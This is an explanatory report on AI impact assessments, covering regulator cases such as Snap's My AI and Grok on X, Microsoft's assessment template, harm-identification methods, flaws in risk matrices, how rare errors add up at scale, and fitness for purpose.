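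### California and Colorado

Several US states require assessments for some uses of personal data, which can include consumer AI uses. Since January 2026, California's privacy regulations have required businesses they cover to complete a risk assessment before starting certain kinds of processing, including using sensitive personal information and using automated tools for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or healthcare. California generally counts the contents of a person's private messages as sensitive, so the summariser would probably need an assessment. The business has to set out the purpose, the benefits, the risks to privacy and the safeguards. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues. The first summaries of these assessments are due to the state privacy agency in April 2028, and the agency can ask for the full documents.

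Colorado's Privacy Act has required a data protection assessment since July 2023 for processing that presents a heightened risk of harm, such as the use of sensitive data and some kinds of profiling. The state's attorney general can demand to see it. Colorado passed a separate AI law in 2024 that called for impact assessments of systems that help make consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and efforts to rewrite it continued, so a company should check the current statute. Even as first passed, the AI law would not have required assessments of most chat assistants and image tools.

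### Snap's My AI

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has published an unusually detailed account of what makes an assessment adequate. The account concerns My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers. Snap released the chatbot to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all users on 19 April. The ICO began investigating in June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October for alleged breaches of Articles 35 and 36, according to the summary on its page *Other decisions*. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI.

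Snap produced the first version of its assessment three days before it launched My AI and had revised it three times by the time the ICO set out its criticisms. Even the fourth version contained only a cursory table of risks, according to the law firm Anthony Collins in *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*. Snap rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the overall risk but did not explain how it had reached those ratings.

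A risk rating without an explanation is nearly useless to a reviewer, who can only accept or reject it. Suppose a company rates a chatbot's risk to teenagers as "medium". If it also explains how often teenagers tell the chatbot about their health and what happens to those messages, the reviewer can ask for the figures.

Snap completed a revised assessment on 22 November 2023, and the ICO accepted it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, the new version made several improvements:

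- Snap considered how far generative AI differed from the technology it had used before, including the effect on the amount of sensitive data it would handle.
- It assessed the risks in more detail, among them the risks to users aged 13 to 17.
- It identified its safeguards clearly and explained how, and to what extent, each would work.

The earlier versions also contained a statement that My AI posed an unmitigated high risk to children. If that had been Snap's real view, Article 36 would have required Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap provided evidence that the statement was a mistake, and the ICO accepted this. Because that rating determines whether a company must consult the regulator, leaving the mistake in suggests that nobody with authority over the launch had read the assessment closely.

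In its final decision of May 2024 (*Decision of the Information Commissioner*, 2024), the ICO checked the revised assessment against each of the four parts that Article 35 requires, found no infringement and did not fine Snap. The finding applies to the position on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, although the assessment should have been done before it.

The ICO looked slightly beyond the paperwork. Its statement closing the case said Snap had demonstrated that it had put appropriate safeguards in place, and called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). But the decision does not consider whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law, as Bird & Bird points out. It also does not consider whether the chatbot gave good answers to a worried 13-year-old. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, noted that the ICO was still scrutinising other aspects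 of the chatbot.

### Grok's image functions on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images depicted child sexual abuse, a figure the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample.

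Ofcom set X a deadline of 9 January 2026 to explain how it was protecting British users, and opened a formal investigation three days later. The investigation was partly about whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Figueiredo (2026) reported for MLex that Ofcom officials told an audience in Edinburgh the case centred on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing. The investigation does not cover xAI.

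The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact.

Neither regulator has yet said publicly whether an assessment preceded the image functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok. This is strong evidence that X left Grok out of its yearly assessments, though it could have written a separate assessment before launch. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and the social network and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either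 way. X might argue that Grok is a different service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments as they please.

X did assess the risk of child sexual abuse material in general. In one report it called the problem a "highly adversarial area" but classified the spread of such material as a "low risk item", on the grounds that its controls were managing it. That rating would have been doubtful for any large social network, and it could hardly be justified once X added a tool that made such images on request. The duty to reassess before a major change exists for situations like this.

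Both cases remain open. In an update of 14 October 2026 to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed its case to the duties on illegal content, which still include the risk assessment. It set aside the duties concerning children without making any findings on them. By then, X had fixed a fault Ofcom had discovered, which let some accounts without a verified age reach pornography. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. The Commission's enforcement list, updated on 6 November, shows no further step on Grok since January. It records that the Commission accepted an action plan from X in July, but the entry does not mention Grok and probably concerns an earlier fine.

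### Judging the document or the product

In the Snap case, the ICO mainly asked whether the company's assessment was good enough. That question is useful because a company that has to explain its ratings may find that it can't. But the quality of an assessment doesn't show whether the product is safe, since a company can assess a dangerous product well or release a safe one without assessing it.

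Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment, and Article 35 separately requires effective measures against the risks. In preliminary findings of November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of failing in both duties over a feed that could draw people into long runs of harmful videos, as Isola (2026) describes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

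In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission found that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that this risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. It also found that Meta had not studied tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings. If they stand, Meta's assessments recorded the same problem year after year without leading the company to take adequate measures.

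A regulator can learn more by comparing the assessment with the service. Ofcom thought Snap's assessment of illegal content did not accurately represent the risks, and reviewed it alongside other evidence, according to *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. For the Grok case, Ofcom planned to have researchers test X and Grok in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. These tests can show what a user could make the product do in those weeks, but Ofcom also needs the company's records to find out what the product did in December and what X's staff knew when they released it.

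The EU's new ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent comes closer to a direct test of the product. It covers systems made for this purpose and, under the deal that the Law Society Gazette reported in *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Abuse detection is one such measure, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. A company whose general image editor will undress anyone on request therefore cannot satisfy the ban with a well-written assessment. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it could have enforced the existing ones more vigorously. The existing duties were broad enough to cover Grok, but after more than ten months neither regulator has decided even provisionally whether X met them, and testing whether an image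 tool blocks requests to undress a stranger should take less time than that.

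## Finding the possible harms and rating them

A team writing an impact assessment lists the harms its feature could cause and judges which of them matter most. The ICO criticised Snap mainly for giving ratings without reasons. The list deserves as much scrutiny as the ratings, because a team will not rate, test for or guard against a harm that nobody thought of.

### Microsoft's impact assessment form

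Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form with five sections. Its companion, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), shows how a team might complete the form for an invented hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds.

The team starts by describing the system in plain language, including who will use it, how they do the task today and what should improve. It also lists the countries and languages the system will cover. Then it brainstorms possible uses, however outlandish, and sorts them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. In the hospital example, allocating beds is an intended use. An insurer refusing to pay for days beyond the predicted stay is an unsupported use, and a staff member hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse. For the message summariser, the intended use is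 catching up on chats after time away. Taking medical instructions from a summary would be a predictable but unsupported use.

The team completes the next section separately for each intended use. After explaining how the system will solve the user's problem, it lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms for each. Ten prompts direct its attention beyond the user, for example to people the system evaluates, relatives, bystanders and anyone who might misuse it. The hospital team divides surgery patients into scheduled and emergency cases, because the predictions may be less accurate for emergency patients, some of whom have no medical history on file. The summariser's table might begin like this:

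| Person | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| User returning to a busy chat | Catches up in seconds | Acts on a summary that reverses what a message said |
| Person who sent a message | Gets a quicker reply | The summary attributes someone else's insult to them |
| Child in the family | A parent notices an urgent message sooner | Gets too much medicine |
| Person the chat is about | None obvious | A summary on a locked screen reveals their pregnancy or debt |

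Only the first of these people chose to use the tool. The form also covers whether the system might work less well for some groups, how difficult its task is, how much control people have over it, and how predictable its environment is. The summariser would look risky on most of these, because people can reasonably disagree about the best summary of a conversation, family chats are unpredictable, and nobody checks a summary before the user reads it.

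The third section covers failure and misuse. The guide suggests thinking like a hacker, considering what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagining a very negative news story about it. Its example is a filter that blocks suspicious websites. The owner of a legitimate site loses visitors if the filter blocks it, and a dishonest owner could learn to trigger warnings on competitors' sites. Similarly, a scammer could write a message that the summariser would present as an urgent request from the user's bank. The team also checks its uses against the Sensitive Use criteria in this section.

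After a section on data, the team lists all the harms in one table and notes its first ideas for safeguards. In the hospital example, patients with low incomes may have left hospital early in the past because they could not afford to stay. The system could learn to predict short stays for them even when they are very ill. The team plans to compare results for this group with those for other patients and to change the design if it finds a gap.

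The final table has no column for severity or likelihood, so it would list a muddled dinner plan and a child's overdose in the same way, and a reviewer would have to work out from the descriptions which to worry about. The sign-off is also fairly undemanding. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document, and at minimum a manager checks that it is complete.

### When the assessment is due

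Goal A1 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires a team to complete the assessment early in development, typically while defining what the product should be. The team must get all required approvals before development starts. It must update and review the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

An early assessment can still change the design, but its safeguards are only plans because nobody has tested anything yet. The update just before release can include evidence from testing. Snap produced the first version of its assessment three days before launching My AI, so it had little time to change the design or add such evidence. Microsoft's 2022 documents are a good published example of the method, but the company has since revised the Standard, so they may not match what its teams do now.

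ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on the same task for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers when to assess a system, who is responsible, and how to approve, record and update the result. The content is close to Microsoft's: the system and its intended uses, the data and models, the setting, the people affected, reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, and the measures the organisation will take. It covers effects on groups and society as well as on individuals. Each organisation must still choose how to rate the harms, so two companies could follow the standard and rate similar products quite differently.

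### Where the list of harms comes from

Many teams begin with a taxonomy, a list of harm types that somebody else has compiled. Shelby and colleagues built a widely used one from a review of computing research, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). It has five types, which Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, summarise. Applied to the summariser, they suggest harms such as these:

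- Allocative harms, in which people lose access to opportunities, information or essential support. A user misses a job interview because the summary left out the invitation.
- Quality-of-service harms, in which a system works worse for some groups. The summariser garbles chats that mix two languages.
- Interpersonal harms, which damage relationships, privacy, autonomy or wellbeing. A summary reveals a secret.
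- Representational harms, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. The summariser describes friendly banter in a dialect as aggressive.
- Social system harms, which are broad effects such as entrenched inequality or environmental damage. Producing 500 million summaries a day uses a lot of electricity.

A list like this is quick to use and helps people think beyond the most familiar harm. Its coverage depends on the research behind it, and Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied representational and allocative harms in more depth than some others. The list also gives little information about how a harm would come about. The child's overdose fits the taxonomy only loosely, under interpersonal harms, which include effects on health.

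Safety engineers instead look for harms by examining how the feature works. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) defines three of their terms. An attribute is an observable property, such as how often summaries reverse the meaning of a message. A criterion is the limit for that property, and a hazard is a condition in which the property is outside its limits and could lead to harm. An engineer might then ask, for each step of the process, what would happen if its output were missing, wrong, late or sent to the wrong place. The summariser could omit a message, merge two people's messages, mention a deadline after it has passed, or display a private chat on a shared tablet.

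This method can find harms that occur when every part works as intended. Suppose the app correctly summarises a message that gives a dose, and the sender then edits the message to correct the dose. If the app does not refresh the summary, the user reads the old dose, although neither the model nor the editing function has failed. A test of the model alone would not find this. Of the 791 published measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles that Rismani and colleagues reviewed, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, but only 25% assessed how users interact with that output; some measures counted in more than one group. A team that begins with the measures it already has will probably concentrate on the model too.

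Past incidents show what has gone wrong, which can persuade a sceptical manager more easily than a hypothetical harm. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database contain many examples. But a new kind of feature has few precedents, and people can't report harms they didn't notice. Someone also has to judge whether the conditions that led to an old failure exist in the new product.

People the feature would affect can tell the team things it doesn't know. Tantalaki and colleagues argue that experts may consider too narrow a range of harms, and that lay people can point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. Someone who shares a phone with a controlling partner would probably think of the locked-screen summary sooner than an engineer would. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for the Council of Europe, recommends asking such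 people to check the team's list, add missing harms and help judge severity. These conversations take time, and a company may not want to describe an unreleased product to outsiders. A few volunteers can't represent 50 million users, but they only need to suggest harms, and the team can then investigate how common those are.

### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can quickly generate long lists of harms. *Farsight* (2024) tests a tool that developers use while writing instructions for a model. The tool finds news of AI incidents related to the planned feature and suggests uses, people affected and possible harms. The developer can edit these suggestions.

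The trial involved 42 people at Google. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on a toxic-text classifier with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

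Participants who used Farsight found an average of 2.4 more harms afterwards than at the start, and those who used Farsight Lite found 3.0 more. Those who used the document found 0.14 fewer, effectively no change. Participants therefore seem to have learned something from the tools that they could apply unaided, at least for the rest of the session. The document may have done badly partly because people had at most 25 minutes to learn and use it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, is more favourable to written forms. Teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imagined video chatbot, and the study concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

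A longer list is useful only if the extra harms are worth considering. Seven raters scored the harms from the Farsight trial for likelihood and severity, three raters to each harm, without knowing which tool a participant had used. The average scores did not change, which suggests the extra harms were no less likely or severe than the others. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this inconsistent, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

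*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier tool, AHA!, which generates examples of how a planned AI system could harm particular groups of people. The RiskLens tool instead searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels the product and each incident by attributes such as technology, field and type of user. A ranking program then picks five incidents based on these labels and the similarity of the descriptions. A language model then writes a scenario for the new product and suggests safeguards. For a digital wallet, RiskLens selected a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the descriptions chose a controversy about the training data of an image generator.

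GPT-4o rated RiskLens's selections above the simpler program's in 86% of comparisons across 50 products. However, GPT-4o had also provided the relevance scores used to train the ranking program, which weakens this evidence. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and reached the same verdict as GPT-4o in 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 students and researchers to plan a risk assessment and then revise it after using RiskLens. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group and nobody independent marked the plans, so part of the improvement could have come from spending longer on them. Participants complained that the tool left out vulnerable groups and safeguards a product already had, and Tang and colleagues added both to its list of attributes.

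None of these trials followed a product to launch, so they cannot show whether the tools find the harms that later occur. The trials also used language models well behind those of late 2026. A current model would probably make better suggestions, but these will not help if the people filling in the form do not think it concerns them.

### Developers who think the form does not apply to them

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation that had tried hard to make responsible AI (RAI) part of its work, with a governance team, templates, training and personal coaching. Most of the data scientists still ignored the subject. One skipped the parts of a template about fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible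 concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. The study covered a single organisation, but the behaviour matches what Krieger described at Meta, where self-assessments became box-checking exercises.

The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about biased hiring or policing software had led developers to think such harms had nothing to do with their own work. They built a tool that writes short stories about harms the developer's own project could cause and selects the ones that are surprising, specific and severe. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs postpones maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down while the one employee who depends on it is inside.

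In the trial, 29 practitioners answered two fairness questions about their own projects, taken from Microsoft's form. They all answered one question without seeing any stories. For the other, some saw the surprising stories and the rest saw plainer ones that an AI model had written from a simple request.

| | Plain stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the question without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
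| Time on the question with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Every participant answered the question without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change in their answers to the second question, but neither would explain why the kind of story made such a difference. One participant who worked on code generation spent two minutes on the first question, listed no harms, and considered the field's societal harms very low. After reading the stories, the same person accepted that a model could work less well on code that was not written in English.

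Microsoft's form can therefore produce very different results depending on what people read before filling it in. But the tool selected the most severe stories, and an AI judge rated 89% of the surprising ones as relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A vivid story about a trapped employee could lead a team to rate a rare harm above a common one. It makes sense to use such stories to list harms but not to rate them. Even with the surprising stories, participants recorded an average of only 2.3 harms for the question, so several people should make their own lists before comparing them.

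### Rating each harm

The framework written for the Council of Europe divides the severity of a harm into scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). A team also needs to estimate how likely the harm is and whether it would fall on people especially vulnerable to it.

A harm can rate high on one of these questions and low on another. A summary that gets the time of a dinner wrong may affect thousands of people, but a quick phone call fixes it. A summary that reveals a pregnancy affects a few people and causes no physical injury, but the disclosure can't be undone. The same error can also rate differently depending on how vulnerable the person is. A healthy adult who takes one extra painkiller will usually be fine, while a small child might need hospital treatment. Similarly, the AI judge used by Kempermann and colleagues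 rated the same advice as less safe for people with several serious problems in their lives.

Reversibility also depends on whether the user notices the error. A user can correct a misleading summary by opening the original message, but one who trusts the summary has no reason to open it. A team that rates the error as "easily reversible" because the original is one tap away should check how often users open the original.

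People interpret words such as "severe" differently, as the disagreement among the Farsight raters suggests. A company can reduce this by defining each level with an example, such as "someone needs medical treatment" for "serious". Two people should then rate each harm separately and discuss any large difference before agreeing on a rating. Their reasons are often more useful to a reviewer than the rating.

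### The trouble with coloured risk matrices

Many companies record their ratings on a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The cells are green, amber or red, and the colour determines what the team must do. The grid is easy to read and makes people consider both likelihood and severity, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

A grid that rates errors by likelihood and severity can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a company calls an error "very unlikely" if it happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses and "unlikely" if it happens in up to 1 in 100. It classes any loss below £1,000 as "minor". One error happens once in 9,000 uses and costs the user £10. Another happens once in 11,000 uses and costs £900. Both losses are "minor", so the £10 error is rated amber because it is "unlikely", and the £900 error is rated green because it is "very unlikely". Yet the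 £900 error costs users more than 70 times as much on average, because it happens almost as often and each loss is 90 times as large.

The bands also treat very different risks as equal. An error in 1 in 20,000 summaries and one in 1 in 20 million are both "very unlikely", but the summariser would make the first 25,000 times a day and the second 25 times. Some companies number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. A death rated 5 for severity is more than five times as bad as an annoyance rated 1, so the result only looks more precise than a colour. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described mathematical faults of this kind in 2008, and showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the frequent risks are the mild ones.

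The grid also rates each harm separately and doesn't show the total, although a feature with 40 green risks might harm more people than a feature with one amber risk. Nor does the grid define whether "unlikely" applies to one use, one user over a year, or the whole product over its lifetime. These probabilities are very different for a feature with millions of users.

### How 1 in 100,000 becomes 100 a day

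Even rare errors in the summariser can cause harm every day, because the app produces 500 million summaries a day. Suppose that 1 summary in 100,000 contains a serious error, such as a reversed instruction about medicine. That makes 5,000 serious errors a day. Most do no damage, because the user ignores the summary, notices that it makes no sense or opens the original. If users act on 2% of them, there are 100 harmful events a day.

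A reviewer could describe the same risk in several ways:

| Viewpoint | Risk of a harmful event |
|---|---|
| One summary | 1 in 5 million |
| One user over a year | About 1 in 1,400 |
| The whole app over a day | 100 events |
| The whole app over a year | 36,500 events |

The developer who rates the risk "very unlikely" is right about any one summary, and the customer service manager who expects to hear about it every day is also right. But the developer's rating would put a harm that is certain to happen on launch day in the lowest likelihood band of the coloured grid. Testers probably wouldn't correct the rating, because someone who read 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a serious error.

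The calculation multiplies three numbers: how many times people use the feature, how often it makes a serious error, and how often someone acts on that error. The company knows the first fairly well. The other two are guesses until somebody measures them, so the team should repeat the calculation with higher and lower values. If users act on 0.5% of the errors, there are 25 harmful events a day, and if they act on 5%, there are 250. Both figures are too high to ignore. The team can also use the calculation to estimate roughly how much a safeguard would help. If showing medical messages word for word prevented nine out of ten serious errors, it would reduce the harmful events from 100 to ten a day.

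An average error rate can hide a group of users at much higher risk. Suppose 5% of the summaries are in a language the model handles badly, and 1 in 10,000 of those contains a serious error. Those users would receive half of the 5,000 daily errors. A team that looked only at the overall rate of 1 in 100,000 would not know that fixing one language could prevent nearly half of the harm.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

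In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what percentage of its weekly users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The percentages were small, but Platformer pointed out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so they represented a very large number of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
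|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers measure exposure rather than harm, since many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT and some may have received a helpful answer. Some users showed more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added up to get a total. Still, the figures show that a company offering a general assistant to the public has to expect many such conversations, even if it offers the product for writing emails.

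Counting by message makes the problem look even smaller. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which Gizmodo calculated was about nine million messages a week. Counting single messages can also miss people whose situation becomes clear only over a longer conversation. In a 2026 update, OpenAI described recognising such risks as a difficult, long-term challenge.

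Rare events are hard to count even for a company that has all the data. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector correctly classified 99% of messages with such signs and 99% of those without. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases but also wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about 1% of its alerts would be genuine. A slightly different detector could therefore give a very different total, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially.

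OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave the response the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer. To estimate the number of harmful events as in the summariser example, a reviewer would need the failure rate in ordinary use, but OpenAI reported only that this rate had fallen by about 65%.

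Before launch, a team can estimate exposure by multiplying the number of expected users by rates from public health surveys. Even a rough estimate would be enough to show that people in crisis belong in the table of those affected. OpenAI had long tested its models' responses to suicide and self-harm, but it did not add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models until much later. It announced that change in October 2025, nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT.

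## What it means for an AI feature to be fit for purpose

Microsoft considers an AI system fit for purpose if it is a valid solution to the problem its designers meant it to solve. On the company's impact assessment form, a team only has to explain how its system will solve the user's problem. Goal A3 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard, "Fit for purpose", applies to every AI system and also requires evidence.

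### The eight requirements of Goal A3

Requirement A3.1 covers the explanation on the form, and the Standard accepts that a problem may have several valid solutions. Defining the problem takes some care. If the summariser's team writes that long chats take too long to read, almost any short text would solve it. But someone who has been away mainly wants to know what has happened and whether anyone needs a reply. A short, fluent summary that leaves out a friend's request for a lift saves reading time but doesn't solve that problem.

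Under A3.2, the team describes the inputs and outputs of each model in the system and how well they represent the concepts they stand for. The summariser's input is the text of the unread messages, which stands for what people have said but represents it badly if half the conversation took place in voice notes. The output stands for what the user needs to know, which depends partly on relationships the model has no information about. "Call me" means one thing from a colleague and another from a parent in hospital. The team also states the limits to generalisation, meaning how far the model's results will hold for people and settings outside the training and test data. Tests on chats between English-speaking adults are weak evidence of how well the summariser will work for teenagers who mix two languages.

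Under A3.3, the team writes a concise definition of the problem and sets release criteria, the results a feature must reach before the company releases it. It needs criteria both for overall performance and for particular types of error. The summariser's might look like this:

| What the team measures | Release criterion |
|---|---|
| People who read only the summary and can tell which messages need a reply | At least 95% |
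| Summaries that omit a direct request to the user | At most 1 in 200 |
| Summaries that attribute a message to the wrong person | At most 1 in 2,000 |
| Summaries that reverse an instruction about medicine | At most 1 in 10 million |

At 500 million summaries a day, the limit on wrong names would still allow 250,000 of them, and a reviewer might well object. The limit for medicine would allow 50 errors a day. If users acted on 2% of those, as in the earlier calculation, there would be one harmful event a day instead of 100. The Standard leaves all such numbers to the team, so a lenient team could choose limits its system already meets.

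The team then writes an evaluation plan for every metric and error type (A3.4), carries it out, records the results before release, and decides how often to repeat the tests (A3.5). It tells customers the intended uses and the evidence that supports each one (A3.6). It must also "communicate with care" about the system's benefits and follow any advice from its lawyers (A3.8).

A3.7 covers uses that the evidence does not support, including those that later evidence refutes. The team can either stop offering the use and tell current customers about the problem, take action to close the gap, or discontinue the system. In each case, it revises and publishes the documentation. A team that chooses to close the gap has no deadline and does not have to suspend the use in the meantime. Goal A5, on human oversight, is stricter in one respect, because it requires a team that misses a release criterion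 to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap.

It is unclear whether the 2026 Standard keeps this goal, because Microsoft has described the new structure but does not appear to have published the text, and its announcement does not mention fitness for purpose. Part of the idea survives in the company's central evaluations, which now put more emphasis on poor accuracy, reliability and robustness, grouped together as "product malfunction". But a team that looks only for malfunctions might measure how often a feature fails without showing that it solves anybody's problem.

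### Why a high score can measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. A3.2 is essentially a check on this, and software that infers emotions from faces shows why the check is necessary.

Developers typically train emotion-recognition software on photographs that people have labelled with emotions such as "happy" or "angry", then report how often it agrees with the labels on other photographs. But the labels record how a face looked to a stranger, which may differ from what the person felt. Suppose the labels match the real feeling in 60% of photographs and the model agrees with the labels in 95%. Because the model differs from the labels in 5% of photographs, it matches the real feeling in somewhere between 55% and 65% of them, yet the developer would still report 95%. Training on more photographs labelled in the same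 way would bring the model closer to the labellers' judgments, but it wouldn't correct their mistakes.

Two papers give good reasons to doubt the labels. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports an analysis of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People also judged the photographs differently depending on whether they knew the scenario, and software that analyses only a face lacks that information. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

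Other research is more favourable. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore carry some information about feelings, but a pattern across thousands of videos may be far too weak for an app to infer what one person feels at one moment. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the science as still in dispute and argue that people express emotion with the whole body and in context. A company selling emotion inference would need evidence that it works for its particular use, which a high score on labelled photographs does not provide.

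The summariser's team could easily make the same mistake by counting how often users open the original messages and treating a fall as a sign that the summaries work. Users would open fewer originals if the summaries were accurate, but also if they were wrong and convincing.

### What Microsoft did about emotion inference

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the functions of Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their own products, that inferred emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these functions on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. On emotions, Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus about what an emotion is, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. It presented the decision as an application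 of the fit-for-purpose goal and said it would analyse all its systems that claim to infer emotions, whether or not they use faces.

Validity explains only part of the decision, because software can detect some attributes, such as a beard, from an image. Microsoft also worried about harm, since customers could use such functions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

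The company kept the functions for some accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. This exception makes sense for detecting smiles, because it tells a blind user what a sighted person would see. It makes less sense for inferring emotions. If a face does not reliably show that someone is angry, inferring anger from it is just as unreliable for blind users, who are also less able to notice a mistake.

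### The assumption that AI products work

People often debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse before anybody has established that it works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that companies, researchers and policymakers all make this mistake. For example, auditors of hiring software commonly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether its scores are valid. Fairness researchers often look for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that the system would be accurate without any changes made for fairness. An explanation of how to improve your chances of a loan is useful only if the model that makes the decision works.

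Whether a product works should be asked before whether it is ethical. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that does not work has no benefits to set against its harms, so it should not be on the market. Performance is also easier to measure than most ethical properties, which makes the result harder for a company to dispute.

To show how products fail, they went through a public collection of more than 800 incidents and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

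| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data have no real connection to the thing predicted, or adequate data do not exist | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
| Engineering failure | The design is wrong, the team builds it badly, or a safety feature is missing | A Nest smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand |
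| Failure after deployment | Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in an unexpected way | A Google search about what to do during a seizure returned advice on what not to do |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates what the product does or sells it for the wrong purpose | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

The groups call for different responses, because a team can add a missing safety feature but can't engineer a way to do an impossible task. In the seizure search, a real product made the same mistake as the summariser that dropped a "not". The model could not handle negation, and a test of ordinary searches might never have exposed the problem.

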